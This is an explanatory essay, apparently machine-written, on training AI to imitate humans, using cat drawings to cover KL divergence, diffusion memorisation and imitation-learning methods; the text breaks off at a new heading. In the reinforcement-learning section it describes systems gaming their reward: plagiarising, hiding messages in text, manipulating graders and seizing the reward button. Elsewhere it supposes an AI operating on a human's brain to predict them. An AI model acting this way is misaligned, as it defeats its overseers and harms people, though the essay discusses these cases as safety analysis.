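# Training AI to draw as a human would, and the limits of imitation as a safety method

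## The proposal to have an AI do what a human would do

Human imitation is an approach to AI safety in which developers train a system to produce what a human would have produced in its place. Human behaviour is familiar and mostly harmless, so a system that stays close to it ought to be mostly harmless too, even if its abilities far exceed ours. Researchers began to develop the idea in the mid-2010s, as part of a wider effort to guess how the machine learning methods of the time would behave if they became far more powerful.

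Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, gave the idea a simple test case in a talk at the EA Global conference in August 2016. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* is the written version. The test case is how to train an AI system to produce the kind of picture a human would draw.

Nobody can write down a rule for drawing as a human would. If ten people are asked to draw a cat, they will produce ten different drawings, none of which is the correct answer, and nobody knows how to compute from a picture's pixels whether a human might have drawn it. Developers therefore work from examples. They can collect many drawings and adjust a model until it gives them high probability, or record pen movements and train a model to copy those. They can also use the method Taylor described in the talk, which trains the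 system to fool a second system, the distinguisher, that predicts whether a picture came from a person or from the machine. In all of these methods, the person who supplies the examples is the demonstrator and the system that learns to draw is the imitator.

In the slides for the talk, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) use pictures only as an illustration, then move directly to the case that matters for safety, imitating humans "engaged in complex and difficult tasks".

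### Why imitation looked safe

With imitation, developers don't have to write down what people want. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues judged in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the research agenda behind the talk, that specifying a complete set of human goals by hand looks impossibly difficult. Having a machine learn the goals from data does not obviously help, because the learned goals could match ours in every case anyone has examined but differ in a case nobody has examined.

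Another item on the same agenda was a system that stops and asks a human whenever its training data leave the right action unclear. Imitation takes this idea to its limit by making the human's advice the whole objective: "do what a trusted human would have done", given some time to think. Taylor and colleagues claim that a system which optimised this objective correctly would do no worse than the trusted human would have done with the system's capabilities. This is reassuring only if the optimisation is correct, and only to someone who would be content for that particular human to have those capabilities.

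The researcher Paul Christiano described the simplest version, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. His essay *Against mimicry* appeared on Arbital, a website where alignment researchers posted explanations and proposals. The idea attracted him because the copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do". It will not plot to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place, and a non-specialist can follow the argument in a minute.

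Christiano also answered some obvious objections. It is unclear what it means for a person to be "in the AI's situation", so he has the user operate the machine by remote control, sending outputs in the same format that the machine will later use. The user will see and remember things that the machine has no access to, so the machine predicts the user's behaviour as well as it can from its own sensor readings. If the user is bad at the task, such as steering a robot arm by hand, a simpler AI can handle the basic motions, and the machine then imitates the user and the simpler AI together. Christiano still rejected simple imitation, because a machine can rarely match human performance exactly.

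These researchers were trying to avoid reinforcement learning, which trains a system to get a high score by whatever behaviour achieves it. In one example from Taylor's talk, a system writes stories and a human grades them. The system's objective is a high grade, and writing a good story is only one way to get it. The system could plagiarise, since copying a passage is easier than detecting the copy. It could hide a message in the text without losing marks. If it were much cleverer than the grader, it could manipulate or coerce the grader. In another example, a robot makes sandwiches and a human observer rewards it by pressing a button. A capable enough robot would get the most reward by taking the button and pressing it itself.

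Taylor and colleagues draw the general point from video games, where a learner that finds a glitch worth a lot of points will exploit it and ignore the parts of the game its programmers cared about. The problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because they get better at finding loopholes.

In theory, greater ability brings an imitator closer to human behavior, because the best possible result is an exact match with the human. If the demonstrators play the game without using glitches, an imitator that uses one is a worse imitator. Christiano made a similar point in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* about a related scheme, in which the human performs a task in a way the machine can copy. He argued that only the human in this scheme chooses actions for their effects on the world. This argument concerns what the training rewards and does not settle what kind of system the training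 produces.

Neither method was unusual, even then. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that systems for object recognition, translation and transcription all copy human labellers, translators and transcribers, although their builders seldom describe the work as imitation. Reinforcement learning and game-playing programs were the exceptions. He expected that imitation would not become dangerous as systems grew, but that it might stop working well enough, and developers would then replace or supplement it.

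Language models were roughly a case of adding other training to imitation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, then train it to imitate expert answers to prompts. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning, using scores from a reward model trained on human preferences. The arguments about both imitation and training for a score therefore apply to the resulting model, since the first two stages use imitation and the third uses a score.

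### Questions, answers and a score

Taylor and colleagues formalized the proposal. In each round, a system receives a question x in ordinary language and must output the sort of answer y that a particular human would give. It learns from a large set of that human's past questions and answers, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ). The problem is to find a training method with a statistical guarantee that the system will eventually and robustly give good answers to new questions. For drawing, x is the request for a cat and y is the picture.

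The agenda aims for strong guarantees. A low average error is not enough where a single mistake could be catastrophic. Another part of the agenda offers as a model the guarantee that a system will make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

Developers need a measurable objective whose score rises whenever the imitation improves. Imitation therefore involves a score, as reinforcement learning does, but the two differ in what earns the highest score. If only a perfect match earns it, then optimizing hard for the score is safe in the way Christiano hoped. But the old problem returns in a milder form if the score leaves something out. For instance, a score that measured only outlines would not change as the cat's whiskers got better or worse. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* restates the same question-and-answer problem and lists two candidate scores: how often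 the imitator fools a distinguisher, and the logarithm of the probability that the imitator assigned to the human's actual answer.

Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether this would scale. To imitate an engineer designing a new type of jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, and building that model could be much harder than training a system to design the engine.

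The formal statement also leaves open whether the system copies the finished drawing, which is an artefact, or the behaviour that produced it. That behaviour is a series of actions, such as drawing one ear, then the other, rubbing out a line, and trying the tail again. A policy describes such behaviour by giving the probability of each possible action in each situation. Many different behaviours can produce the same artefact, and a machine may fill in every pixel at once. A system trained to imitate artefacts meets its training objective if the picture is right, regardless of how it made the picture.

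Taylor's objective concerns the picture and the 2016 problem concerns the answer, whereas Christiano's copycat copies what its user does. The difference matters because a system can cause harm while producing its output. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system whose goal is to do what a trusted human would have done, and which might perform surgery on that human's brain to find out. Its answer could match the human's perfectly, even though no decent person would have reached it that way. A promise that a system will never do anything its user wouldn't do therefore has to cover how the system reaches a result as well as the result itself.

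The distinction between the steps and the finished result is somewhat less clear for text. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, so every token is both a step and a part of the result. Zeng and colleagues set out the probability of the whole answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. People, however, delete, go back and look things up as they write, and unless someone records all this, the training data contain only the final text.

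### Measuring the distance between imitator and human

Different people draw a cat differently, and the same person draws it differently each time. An AI that draws as people do must therefore imitate a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible drawing, with the probabilities adding up to one. This distribution is too large to write out as a list, since even a grid of 28 by 28 black or white pixels allows about 10²³⁶ different pictures. A model instead uses a procedure that computes the probabilities or produces drawings at the right rates, and training adjusts that procedure.

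To say that one imitator is closer to the human than another, one needs a measure of the gap between two distributions. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence, measured in nats, is the sum over every possible drawing x of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the probability under P. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) compares the two possible orders. In either order, the divergence is never negative and is zero when the distributions match. The order still matters because KL(human‖imitator) averages over what people draw, while KL(imitator‖human) averages over what the imitator draws.

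Suppose that when people are asked to draw a cat, they draw a face 70% of the time, a whole body 25% and a scribble 5%. Imitator A always draws a face, while imitator B draws all three but in the wrong proportions.

| | Face | Body | Scribble | KL(human‖imitator) | KL(imitator‖human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 25% | 5% | | |
| Imitator A | 100% | 0% | 0% | infinite | 0.36 nats |
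| Imitator B | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.34 nats | 0.56 nats |

For B with the human first, the sum is 0.70 · ln(0.70/0.40) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.20) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.40), or 0.392 + 0.056 − 0.104, which comes to 0.34. With B first, it is −0.224 − 0.045 + 0.832, or 0.56, and the scribbles contribute the only positive term. A's finite figure is ln(1/0.70).

A's figure is infinite because it never draws the bodies and scribbles that people do. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, explains that with the human first, the penalty for an outcome that people produce grows without limit as the imitator's probability for it falls to zero. With the imitator first, an outcome that the imitator never produces adds nothing. So B is the better imitator by the first measure and A by the second. Both verdicts make some sense. Any single drawing from A could pass for a person's, though a hundred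 together would show what is missing. B leaves nothing out, but it scribbles eight times as often as people do.

The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters for the copycat's promise. Suppose an imitator behaves exactly like the human 99% of the time and does something no human would ever do in the remaining 1%. KL(human‖imitator) is then ln(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats, which looks like near-perfect imitation, while KL(imitator‖human) is infinite. Only the second measure rules out acts the human would never commit, but the most common way to train an imitator, having it predict what people produced, minimises the first. Amos notes that the usual training loss, the cross-entropy, equals KL(human‖imitator) plus a quantity that depends only on the human distribution.

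The order of the two distributions wouldn't matter if the imitator could match people exactly, since the divergence would then be zero either way. *Surprisal-Rényi Free Energy* (2026) states more generally that the two orders have the same best answer when the model can represent the true distribution, but different ones when it can't, which is called misspecification. The standard example is fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two humps. Minimising the divergence with the true distribution first tends to stretch the curve over both humps and the gap between them. With the model first, the curve often covers one hump and misses the other.

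KL divergence also ignores which differences people care about. It measures a misplaced whisker and a hidden message only as changes in probability. Arbital's *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* therefore considers scores that weight some aspects of behaviour more heavily than others. In the simplest case, a human answers questions with a number, and the imitator fits a bell curve to the answers and samples its own answer from the curve. This copies only the average and the spread. If people answer 0 half the time and 100 the other half, the imitator's most likely answers are around 50, which nobody gave. The note leaves open how safe such selective copying is, because the system may be doing something dangerous wherever it departs from how a human would do the task.

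## Learning from finished drawings by predicting them

The most direct way to train an imitator is to give it finished drawings and adjust it until it would have predicted them. The developers supply a collection of drawings x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, usually with captions such as "a cat", and no information about how anybody made them. The imitator assigns a probability Q(x) to every possible drawing, and its score is the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the real ones:

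(1/n) · [ln Q(x₁) + ln Q(x₂) + … + ln Q(xₙ)]

This is likelihood training, and it gives the developers a distribution Q from which they can sample new pictures. Arbital calls the method "retrodiction" because the developers must be able to show in hindsight that the human's actual drawing was likely.

In the earlier example of cat drawings, imitator B, which scribbled far too often, scores −1.09 nats per drawing on average. A model with exactly the human proportions scores −0.75, the best possible score. The difference, 0.34, is B's KL(human‖imitator) from the table. An imitator can't raise its score by hiding messages in its own pictures, because it is scored only on how well it predicts the humans' drawings.

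Q(x) is hard to compute because the probabilities of all possible pictures must add up to one. One solution is to predict the picture piece by piece and multiply the probabilities, as language models do with text. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues thought another method, the variational autoencoder, was particularly promising.

### Autoencoders and running a process backwards

A variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, has a decoder that turns a short list of random numbers, the code z, into a picture. One number might come to control the size of the cat's ears and another whether the cat has a body. To make a new picture, the developers pick a random code and decode it.

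The probability of a particular drawing is then a total over all the codes that could have produced it, and there are far too many to add up. A second network, the encoder E, therefore takes the drawing and estimates which codes probably produced it. Whatever the encoder does, the following holds:

ln Q(x) ≥ average of ln Q(x|z) − KL( E(z|x) ‖ P(z) )

The average runs over codes from the encoder, and random codes come from the distribution P(z). The first term is high if the decoder can rebuild the drawing from its code. The second lowers the total if the encoder relies on codes that P(z) rarely produces. Training raises the right-hand side, and hopefully the true log-probability with it. The two sides are equal only if the encoder exactly inverts the decoder, giving each code the probability that the drawing came from it.

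Taylor and colleagues worried about this step. They wrote that variational autoencoders can only efficiently imitate a human who uses "reversible" algorithms, and called this a fairly strict limitation. Suppose a demonstrator signs each drawing with a long number, the product of two large primes she has chosen. A decoder could do the same quickly, but the encoder would have to recover the primes from the number, and nobody knows a quick way to do that with ordinary computers. Taylor and colleagues left open which tasks reversible models can perform, and whether extra information could make other tasks reversible. In this example, the demonstrator could provide that information by writing the primes next to each drawing.

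### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Diffusion models have no encoder that needs to work out how a picture came about. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, describe them as nothing more than image denoisers. Training repeats a simple exercise many times:

1. Take a drawing x from the collection, and pick a noise level t at random.
2. Generate a picture ε of pure noise, with an independent random value for every pixel.
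3. Mix the two into a noised picture x′ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε. The number aₜ is 1 when there is no noise and falls to 0 when nothing of the drawing is left.
4. Give the network x′ and t, have it predict ε, and adjust it to reduce the squared error ‖ε − f(x′, t)‖².

For instance, suppose a pixel has the value 1 and aₜ is 0.64. If the noise for that pixel is −0.5, the noised pixel is 0.8 · 1 + 0.6 · (−0.5) = 0.5. If the network predicts noise of −0.4, its squared error on that pixel is 0.01.

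To generate a picture of a cat, the developers start from pure noise, have the network predict the noise, remove a little of it and repeat, perhaps fifty times. The small steps matter because almost any cat is still possible at the start, so the network's best guess is a blur. The guesses sharpen as a particular cat emerges. The developers also give the network the caption, which a language model has turned into numbers, so that it produces a cat and not a horse.

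Training a diffusion model to minimize squared error is an indirect form of likelihood training. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues note in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) that the gap between the network's denoising and perfect denoising puts an upper limit on the KL divergence between the real pictures and the generated ones.

Diffusion only partly resolves the 2016 worry. It removes the need for a learned encoder, since adding noise is a fixed rule that works on any drawing, however the demonstrator made it. The underlying difficulty probably remains. In the example of the primes, the network would have to complete a half-erased number so that the result was again a product of two large primes, and there may be no quick way to do this. A broader complaint on Arbital is that even if a machine could efficiently do what the human does, likelihood training might have no efficient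 model that provably gives the human's behaviour a high probability. This hardly matters for drawing cats but could matter for an AI that imitates engineers or mathematicians.

Diffusion is now the standard way to generate images. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the generators available on 1 October 2026 and found that most are based on it. According to *LogicVal* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, Alibaba's Qwen-Image uses diffusion, while FLUX.1-dev uses flow matching, a closely related method in which the network learns how fast and in which direction each pixel should change as noise becomes a picture. OpenAI's GPT Image instead predicts the picture piece by piece. Google has not published enough about Gemini's image generation for anyone to classify it.

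Many diffusion models still use autoencoders. They remove noise from a compressed code, which takes less computation than working on the pixels, and then use a decoder to turn the code into a picture. *Déjà VAE* (2026), a paper on detecting generated images, lists such decoders for Stable Diffusion, FLUX and other model families.

Some developers also add reinforcement learning, as in the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026). Like a chatbot, the resulting model is not a pure imitator, because it has also been trained to produce outputs that earn a high reward.

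### Why a perfect fit would only copy

In likelihood training, a model gets the highest possible score on a collection of n different drawings by giving each one a probability of 1/n and every other picture a probability of zero. Developers don't want such a model, because it can only reproduce its training set. They can detect this by keeping some drawings back for testing, since the model would score minus infinity on any drawing it wasn't trained on.

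The same is true of diffusion, and Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain how it happens. For a noised picture x′, a perfect denoiser works out the probability Wᵢ that x′ began as the training picture xᵢ:

Wᵢ ∝ exp( −‖x′ − √aₜ · xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − aₜ) )

It then moves x′ towards every training picture at once, in proportion to these weights. As x′ gets closer to one of them, that picture's weight grows, so the pull towards it gets stronger.

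Suppose each picture is a single pixel, the training set has one black picture (−1) and one white (+1), and the noised pixel is at 0.2. When much noise remains (aₜ = 0.64), the chance that the pixel began as white is 71%. When little noise remains (aₜ = 0.96), that chance is more than 99.99%. By the end of the process, a single training picture has all the weight, and the output is a copy of it. Bonnaire and colleagues note that a perfectly fitted model would avoid copying only if the number of training pictures grew exponentially with the number of pixels.

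In practice, diffusion models generate many pictures that nobody drew, and each one is evidence that the network has failed to minimise its training error. Random failures would produce rubbish, so we need to explain why these failures look like sensible new pictures.

Kamb and Ganguli's answer lies in two built-in limitations of the convolutional networks they studied. The network updates each pixel using only the pixels near it, and it applies the same rule everywhere in the picture, so it has little information about where a pixel is. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best denoiser possible under these limits. That denoiser moves each small neighbourhood of pixels towards whichever training patch it most resembles, and distant neighbourhoods can end up matching patches from different pictures. The result is a new picture, a mosaic of training patches that is locally consistent.

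Their simplest example has only two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect denoiser could generate only those two. A denoiser that works on patches of 3 by 3 pixels also generates blotchy patterns in which every pixel matches the majority colour of the patch around it. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

Unusually for this field, the theory can be checked one picture at a time. Kamb and Ganguli computed what their denoiser would produce from a given picture of noise, then ran a trained network from the same noise and compared the pixels. Their denoiser needs no training, only a measurement of how large a neighbourhood the network uses at each stage. This neighbourhood shrinks from a large part of the picture to 3 by 3 pixels. The table gives the median r² over 100 pictures, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows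 how well a perfect denoiser, which only copies, predicts the same outputs.

| Training pictures | Patch theory | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, network with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The last row matters most for current systems because most large generators use attention. Attention lets distant parts of a picture influence each other directly, which breaks the theory's main assumption. The patch theory still predicts a good part of the output. In many cases the network seems to have turned the mosaic into a coherent object, for instance by isolating a foreground and smoothing the background. But nobody has a comparable theory of what attention adds, and all of these pictures were tiny.

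The theory also explains a well-known defect, in which networks trained on pictures of clothing generate trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Kamb and Ganguli's denoiser makes the same mistakes from the same noise. Late in the process each pixel depends on a neighbourhood less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture turns into a leg without any information about how many legs there already are.

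This is a problem for anyone who wants a model to imitate people, because the limitation that lets it produce something new also makes it produce things that no human would. People vary their drawings too, but not by stitching together patches that are consistent only with their neighbors.

Bonnaire and colleagues looked at the timing instead. They trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces, and checked at intervals during training how good the generated faces were and how many were copies. They counted a face as a copy if its distance from the nearest training photograph was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest.

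The networks began producing good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many pictures they were trained on. They began copying later, after roughly 300 steps for every picture in the training set, so copying would start at about 300,000 steps with 1,000 pictures and about 3 million with 10,000. A developer who stops training between those two points gets a network that produces good new faces, even though it would have started copying with more training. If the training set is large enough for the network's size, the network never starts copying, because it doesn't have the capacity to store the individual pictures.

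Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delayed copying in proportion to their size, even in runs that used the whole set at every step, so that each picture came up equally often whatever the size of the set. The number of times the network has processed each picture therefore does not determine when copying begins. They attribute the delay to networks learning smooth functions before jagged ones. The smooth part of the denoising rule is nearly the same for any large sample of faces, while the part that singles out individual training pictures is jagged and takes longer to learn.

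The two accounts are compatible, though Bonnaire and colleagues argue that the delay is the more basic reason models don't copy, since models also shift from making new pictures to copying when other restraints are present. They tested networks with 1 million to 16 million parameters, far fewer than commercial generators have, and mostly used a simpler training algorithm than developers do. On either account, whether an imitator draws or copies depends on the network's design, the amount of data and when training stops, not on the training objective.

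### How often generators copy

Large generators copy some of their training pictures. Nasr and colleagues looked for the worst cases in Stable Diffusion, an open model trained on 160 million images, and Imagen, a larger model from Google. They took the captions of the most frequently repeated training pictures, generated 500 images for each caption and looked for groups of at least ten that were nearly identical. Different noise normally leads to different pictures, so such a group suggests a copy. They also tried the most unusual pictures in each training set, and trained 16 small models on CIFAR-10.

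| Model | What they tried | Training pictures copied |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated pictures | 109 |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual pictures | 0 |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated pictures | 23 |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual pictures | 3 |
| 16 small models | about a million images without captions | 1,280 (2.5% of the set) |

For Stable Diffusion, this is about one copy per 3,200 pictures tried, even though Nasr and colleagues had chosen the pictures most likely to be copied. Nearly all the copied pictures occurred at least 100 times in the training data. Imagen's rate was far higher, which they attributed to a larger network, longer training and a smaller dataset. That fits what Bonnaire and colleagues later found in small models.

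Another of their results is harder to reconcile with a safe period before copying begins. As their small models improved during training, the success rate of a test for whether a given picture had been in the training set rose from 7% to nearly 100%. The test detects much fainter traces than an outright copy, so a model can pass Bonnaire and colleagues' check and still retain a good deal about individual pictures.

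Removing duplicates from the training data reduces copying but doesn't eliminate it. Somepalli (2023), in *Understanding Data Replication in Diffusion Models*, found that duplicated pictures led to copying only when their captions were duplicated too. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that even systems trained on deduplicated data produce what he called template verbatims, which reproduce most of a training picture but change part of it. He extracted training images from several systems, including Midjourney v4. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), however, reports that many of the supposed copies from Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had removed duplicates, are not very similar to the originals.

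We can learn little from these figures about the generators people use today. The newest study, *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026), still tests Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, on 500 prompts that researchers already knew to produce copies. Such a test can show whether a remedy works, but not how often copying happens in ordinary use. To test the later model SDXL as well, researchers for *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) first had to make it memorise 51 pictures, because there were so few confirmed copies. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier extractions also relied on help such as known captions or access to the training set. Copies are harder to find without that help, and commercial developers seldom publish their training data.

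A machine that copies a human's drawing fails to imitate how people draw, even though the drawing itself is human work, because a person asked to draw a cat doesn't normally hand in someone else's drawing. Plagiarism is also a problem for oversight, since a human judge may not notice it.

### What the score cannot show

Suppose an imitator of cat drawings scores −1.09 nats. In the example, we could tell that this score was poor only because we knew the human proportions and could work out that the best possible score was −0.75. With real drawings, nobody knows the best possible score, because it depends on how much people's drawings vary, which is part of what the model is supposed to learn. We can therefore use the score to compare models on the same drawings, but not to tell whether any of them is good.

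Arbital lists this as a disadvantage of likelihood training and gives the example of Sudoku, where the humans always solve their puzzles and the imitator can't. If a puzzle has 50 empty squares and the imitator gives each of the nine digits an equal chance in every one, it scores −110 on the human's solution. An imitator that had learned a few of the rules would score somewhat higher. A developer couldn't tell from either score alone that the imitator fails at the task. A developer who knew that each puzzle has one solution, and that people always find it, would know that the best possible score is zero, but this knowledge comes from outside the training data. A distinguisher could use it directly by checking whether the grid obeys the rules.

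Drawings have few rules of this kind, but clocks are an exception. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) tested image generators on clock faces. When the request gave no time, about 61% of the images showed only clocks set to ten past ten. When the request gave a time in digits, the twelve models tested on both of the study's platforms got the image fully right 52% to 54% of the time. Advertisers usually photograph watches at ten past ten, so a generator that does the same when no time is requested may be imitating its data faithfully. A clock that doesn't show the requested time is a mistake, and the researchers could measure how common such mistakes were because they knew what a correct clock looked like.

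## Learning the act of drawing, stroke by stroke

Developers can also record people as they draw and train an imitator to copy their movements. The imitator is then a policy that assigns a probability to every possible next pen movement, given the drawing so far. It is closer to Christiano's copycat than to a generator that fills in every pixel at once.

### A drawing as a list of actions

An early example is sketch-rnn, a network that Ha and Eck introduced in *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings* (2017). Their data came from *Quick, Draw!*, an online game in which players have less than 20 seconds to draw an object such as a cat or a fire engine. Ha and Eck began with 75 kinds of object and 75,000 drawings of each. The collection later grew to about 50 million drawings of 345 kinds of object, according to *Geometric Understanding of Sketches* (2022).

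Each action in sketch-rnn's format consists of five numbers. Two of them give the distance the pen moves across and up from the previous point. The other three are a code for what happens next: the pen draws a line to the next point, lifts, or stops for good. With the pen already on the paper, a cat's two pointed ears might look like this:

| Across | Up | Pen | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | draw | line up to the tip of the left ear |
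| 10 | −20 | lift | line down, then the pen leaves the paper |
| 30 | 0 | draw | pen crosses the head without a line and comes down |
| 10 | 20 | draw | line up to the tip of the right ear |
| 10 | −20 | lift | line down, then the pen leaves the paper |
| 0 | 0 | stop | the drawing ends |

Behaviour cloning trains a policy π to predict each action a from the situation s in which the demonstrator took it, which here is the drawing so far. For a drawing of T actions, the score is

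ln π(a₁|s₁) + ln π(a₂|s₂) + … + ln π(a_T|s_T)

The actions completely determine the drawing, so this sum is the log probability that the policy would produce the whole recorded sequence. Behaviour cloning is therefore likelihood training again, applied to the sequence instead of the picture. The order of the strokes now affects the score. If the demonstrator starts with the left ear, an imitator that always starts with the right one gets a very low score, even if the finished pictures are identical.

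Sketch-rnn takes the previous action, updates an internal memory of the drawing so far, and outputs probabilities for the next action. It predicts the pen's next position with a mixture of 20 bell curves, because a single curve would centre on the nose if half of all people drew the left eye next and half drew the right. Ha and Eck also trained a version as a variational autoencoder, which can redraw a sketch it is given.

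Learning when to stop was difficult because a person stops only once per drawing. Earlier systems gave rare events like this extra weight, which the developers tuned by hand. Ha and Eck instead padded every drawing with "stop" actions to the length of the longest one, which gave the network many more examples of stopping.

The trained network could finish a half-drawn sketch in several different ways. When Ha and Eck gave the cat version a cat with three eyes, it redrew the cat with two. When they gave it a toothbrush, it drew something shaped like a toothbrush with cat features such as ears and whiskers. The network was hard to train on drawings of more than about 300 points, and a version trained on all 75 kinds of object at once mixed up their features. For harder subjects, such as frogs and mermaids, the network's lines were smooth and rounded, like an average of many people's drawings.

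Ha and Eck also noticed a weakness in the score. Most of the points in a simple drawing of a face belong to the outline of the head, and few to the eyes and mouth. A model can therefore score better than another by drawing the outline slightly more accurately, even if it draws the eyes and mouth badly.

### Programs, strokes and text

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) modelled handwritten characters without a neural network, two years before sketch-rnn. The model treats a character as a small program that builds strokes out of simple movements and specifies where each stroke begins in relation to the others. The program includes some randomness, so running it again gives the same character in slightly different handwriting. From a single example of an unfamiliar character, the model infers a program that could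 have produced it and can then write new versions. The researchers asked human judges to compare these with versions drawn by people.

Sketch-rnn needed 70,000 training drawings for each kind of object. The program model could learn from one example because its designers had already built in a lot of knowledge about how people write. Sketch-rnn needed no built-in account of what a stroke was for, but it also had no explicit representation of a stroke as a unit.

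Some recent models generate drawings stroke by stroke again. *Generating Sketches in a Hierarchical Auto-Regressive Process for Flexible Sketch Drawing Manipulation* (Zang, Gao and Fang, 2025) presents Sketch-HARP, which draws each stroke in three stages. It predicts which stroke comes next, then where on the canvas it should start, and finally the pen movements that draw it. Between strokes, the user can remove one or insert another, and the model continues from there.

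The relations between strokes matter a lot in this design. A small circle on a bus could be a wheel or a window, depending on whether it sits below the body or inside it. When Zang and colleagues removed the part of the network that learns these relations, the share of redrawn sketches that a classifier could recognise fell from 90% to 75% on one set of objects and from 88% to 62% on another.

General language models can also draw by writing text in a format such as SVG, which lists lines and shapes by their coordinates. They learn from finished files, where the order of the shapes may not be the order in which anyone drew them, so they imitate the finished drawing rather than the act of drawing. Other agents choose strokes that will fool a distinguisher, and need no recorded movements.

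### How one wrong stroke leads to others

During training, sketch-rnn predicts each movement from points that a person drew. When it draws by itself, it has to continue from its own points. If it puts one line in the wrong place, the canvas is unlike any in its training data, so its next prediction is likely to be worse. That takes the drawing even further from the training data. Researchers call this compounding error.

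*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the number of extra mistakes an imitator can be expected to make. Suppose a drawing takes T actions, and the imitator makes a mistake with probability ε on canvases that the demonstrator produced. The chance of at least one mistake in a drawing is at most Tε. In the worst case, a mistake spoils up to T actions, so the expected number of extra mistakes is at most T · Tε = T²ε.

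With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 10 mistakes per drawing. If mistakes did not affect later actions, there would be Tε, or 0.1.

The worst case can arise even in a simple drawing task. Ross and colleagues cite a formula by Kääriäinen for the expected number of errors in a sequence where each item depends on the one before. It applies to an imitator that draws a tabby's tail with 100 stripes, alternating black and white, and chooses each colour by looking only at the last stripe. If it repeats a colour by mistake, every later stripe is the opposite of the demonstrator's until another mistake reverses the error. With a 0.001 chance of a mistake at each stripe, the imitator makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per tail but gets an average of 4.7 stripes wrong.

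### Asking the demonstrator to correct the imitator

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which gets the demonstrator's advice on the canvases the imitator actually produces. Applied to drawing, it works as follows:

1. The demonstrator makes some drawings, and the developers train an imitator on them by behaviour cloning.
2. The imitator draws. In some versions the demonstrator takes over for a random share of the actions, which keeps early attempts from going completely off course.
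3. For each canvas that came up along the way, the demonstrator says what they would do next.
4. The developers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new imitator on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and keep the imitator that does best on a final test.

After a few rounds, the training data contain misplaced ears and stray lines, together with what a person would do about them.

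The improved limit is uTε, where ε is the imitator's error rate on its own canvases and u is the most extra mistakes that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator finishes the drawing. If u is 1, the limit in the earlier example falls from 10 extra mistakes to 0.1. DAgger's full guarantee adds a constant that does not grow with T and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

The comparison of 10 with 0.1 somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because it uses the same ε for both methods, and an error rate of 0.001 is harder to reach on a messy canvas than on a human's tidy one. It also assumes that people can recover from any single mistake. A stray whisker does little harm, but if the imitator starts the cat's head at the edge of the paper, even a good artist can't fit the body in. In such cases u can be as large as T, and the limit is no better than for plain cloning.

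DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, where a person gave the demonstrations, and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*, where a planning program did. Unlike a program, a person teaching it to draw could get tired, because they would have to choose the next action 1,000 times for every ten drawings of 100 actions, often for canvases they would never have made.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) reduces this burden with an imitator that asks the demonstrator what to do only when it is uncertain. The imitator keeps several models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. When the models' predictions differ, these minimum probabilities add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator lets the demonstrator choose the action. In a toy problem about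 restaurant recommendations, it asked the demonstrator about 490 times in 32,768 steps.

Cohen and colleagues also dropped the earlier guarantees' assumption that the imitator can always start again. The assumption holds for drawing, where a spoiled sheet can be thrown away, but not for their example of a sales representative who writes to clients, because a damaged relationship can't be restarted.

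### Does a longer drawing have to be worse?

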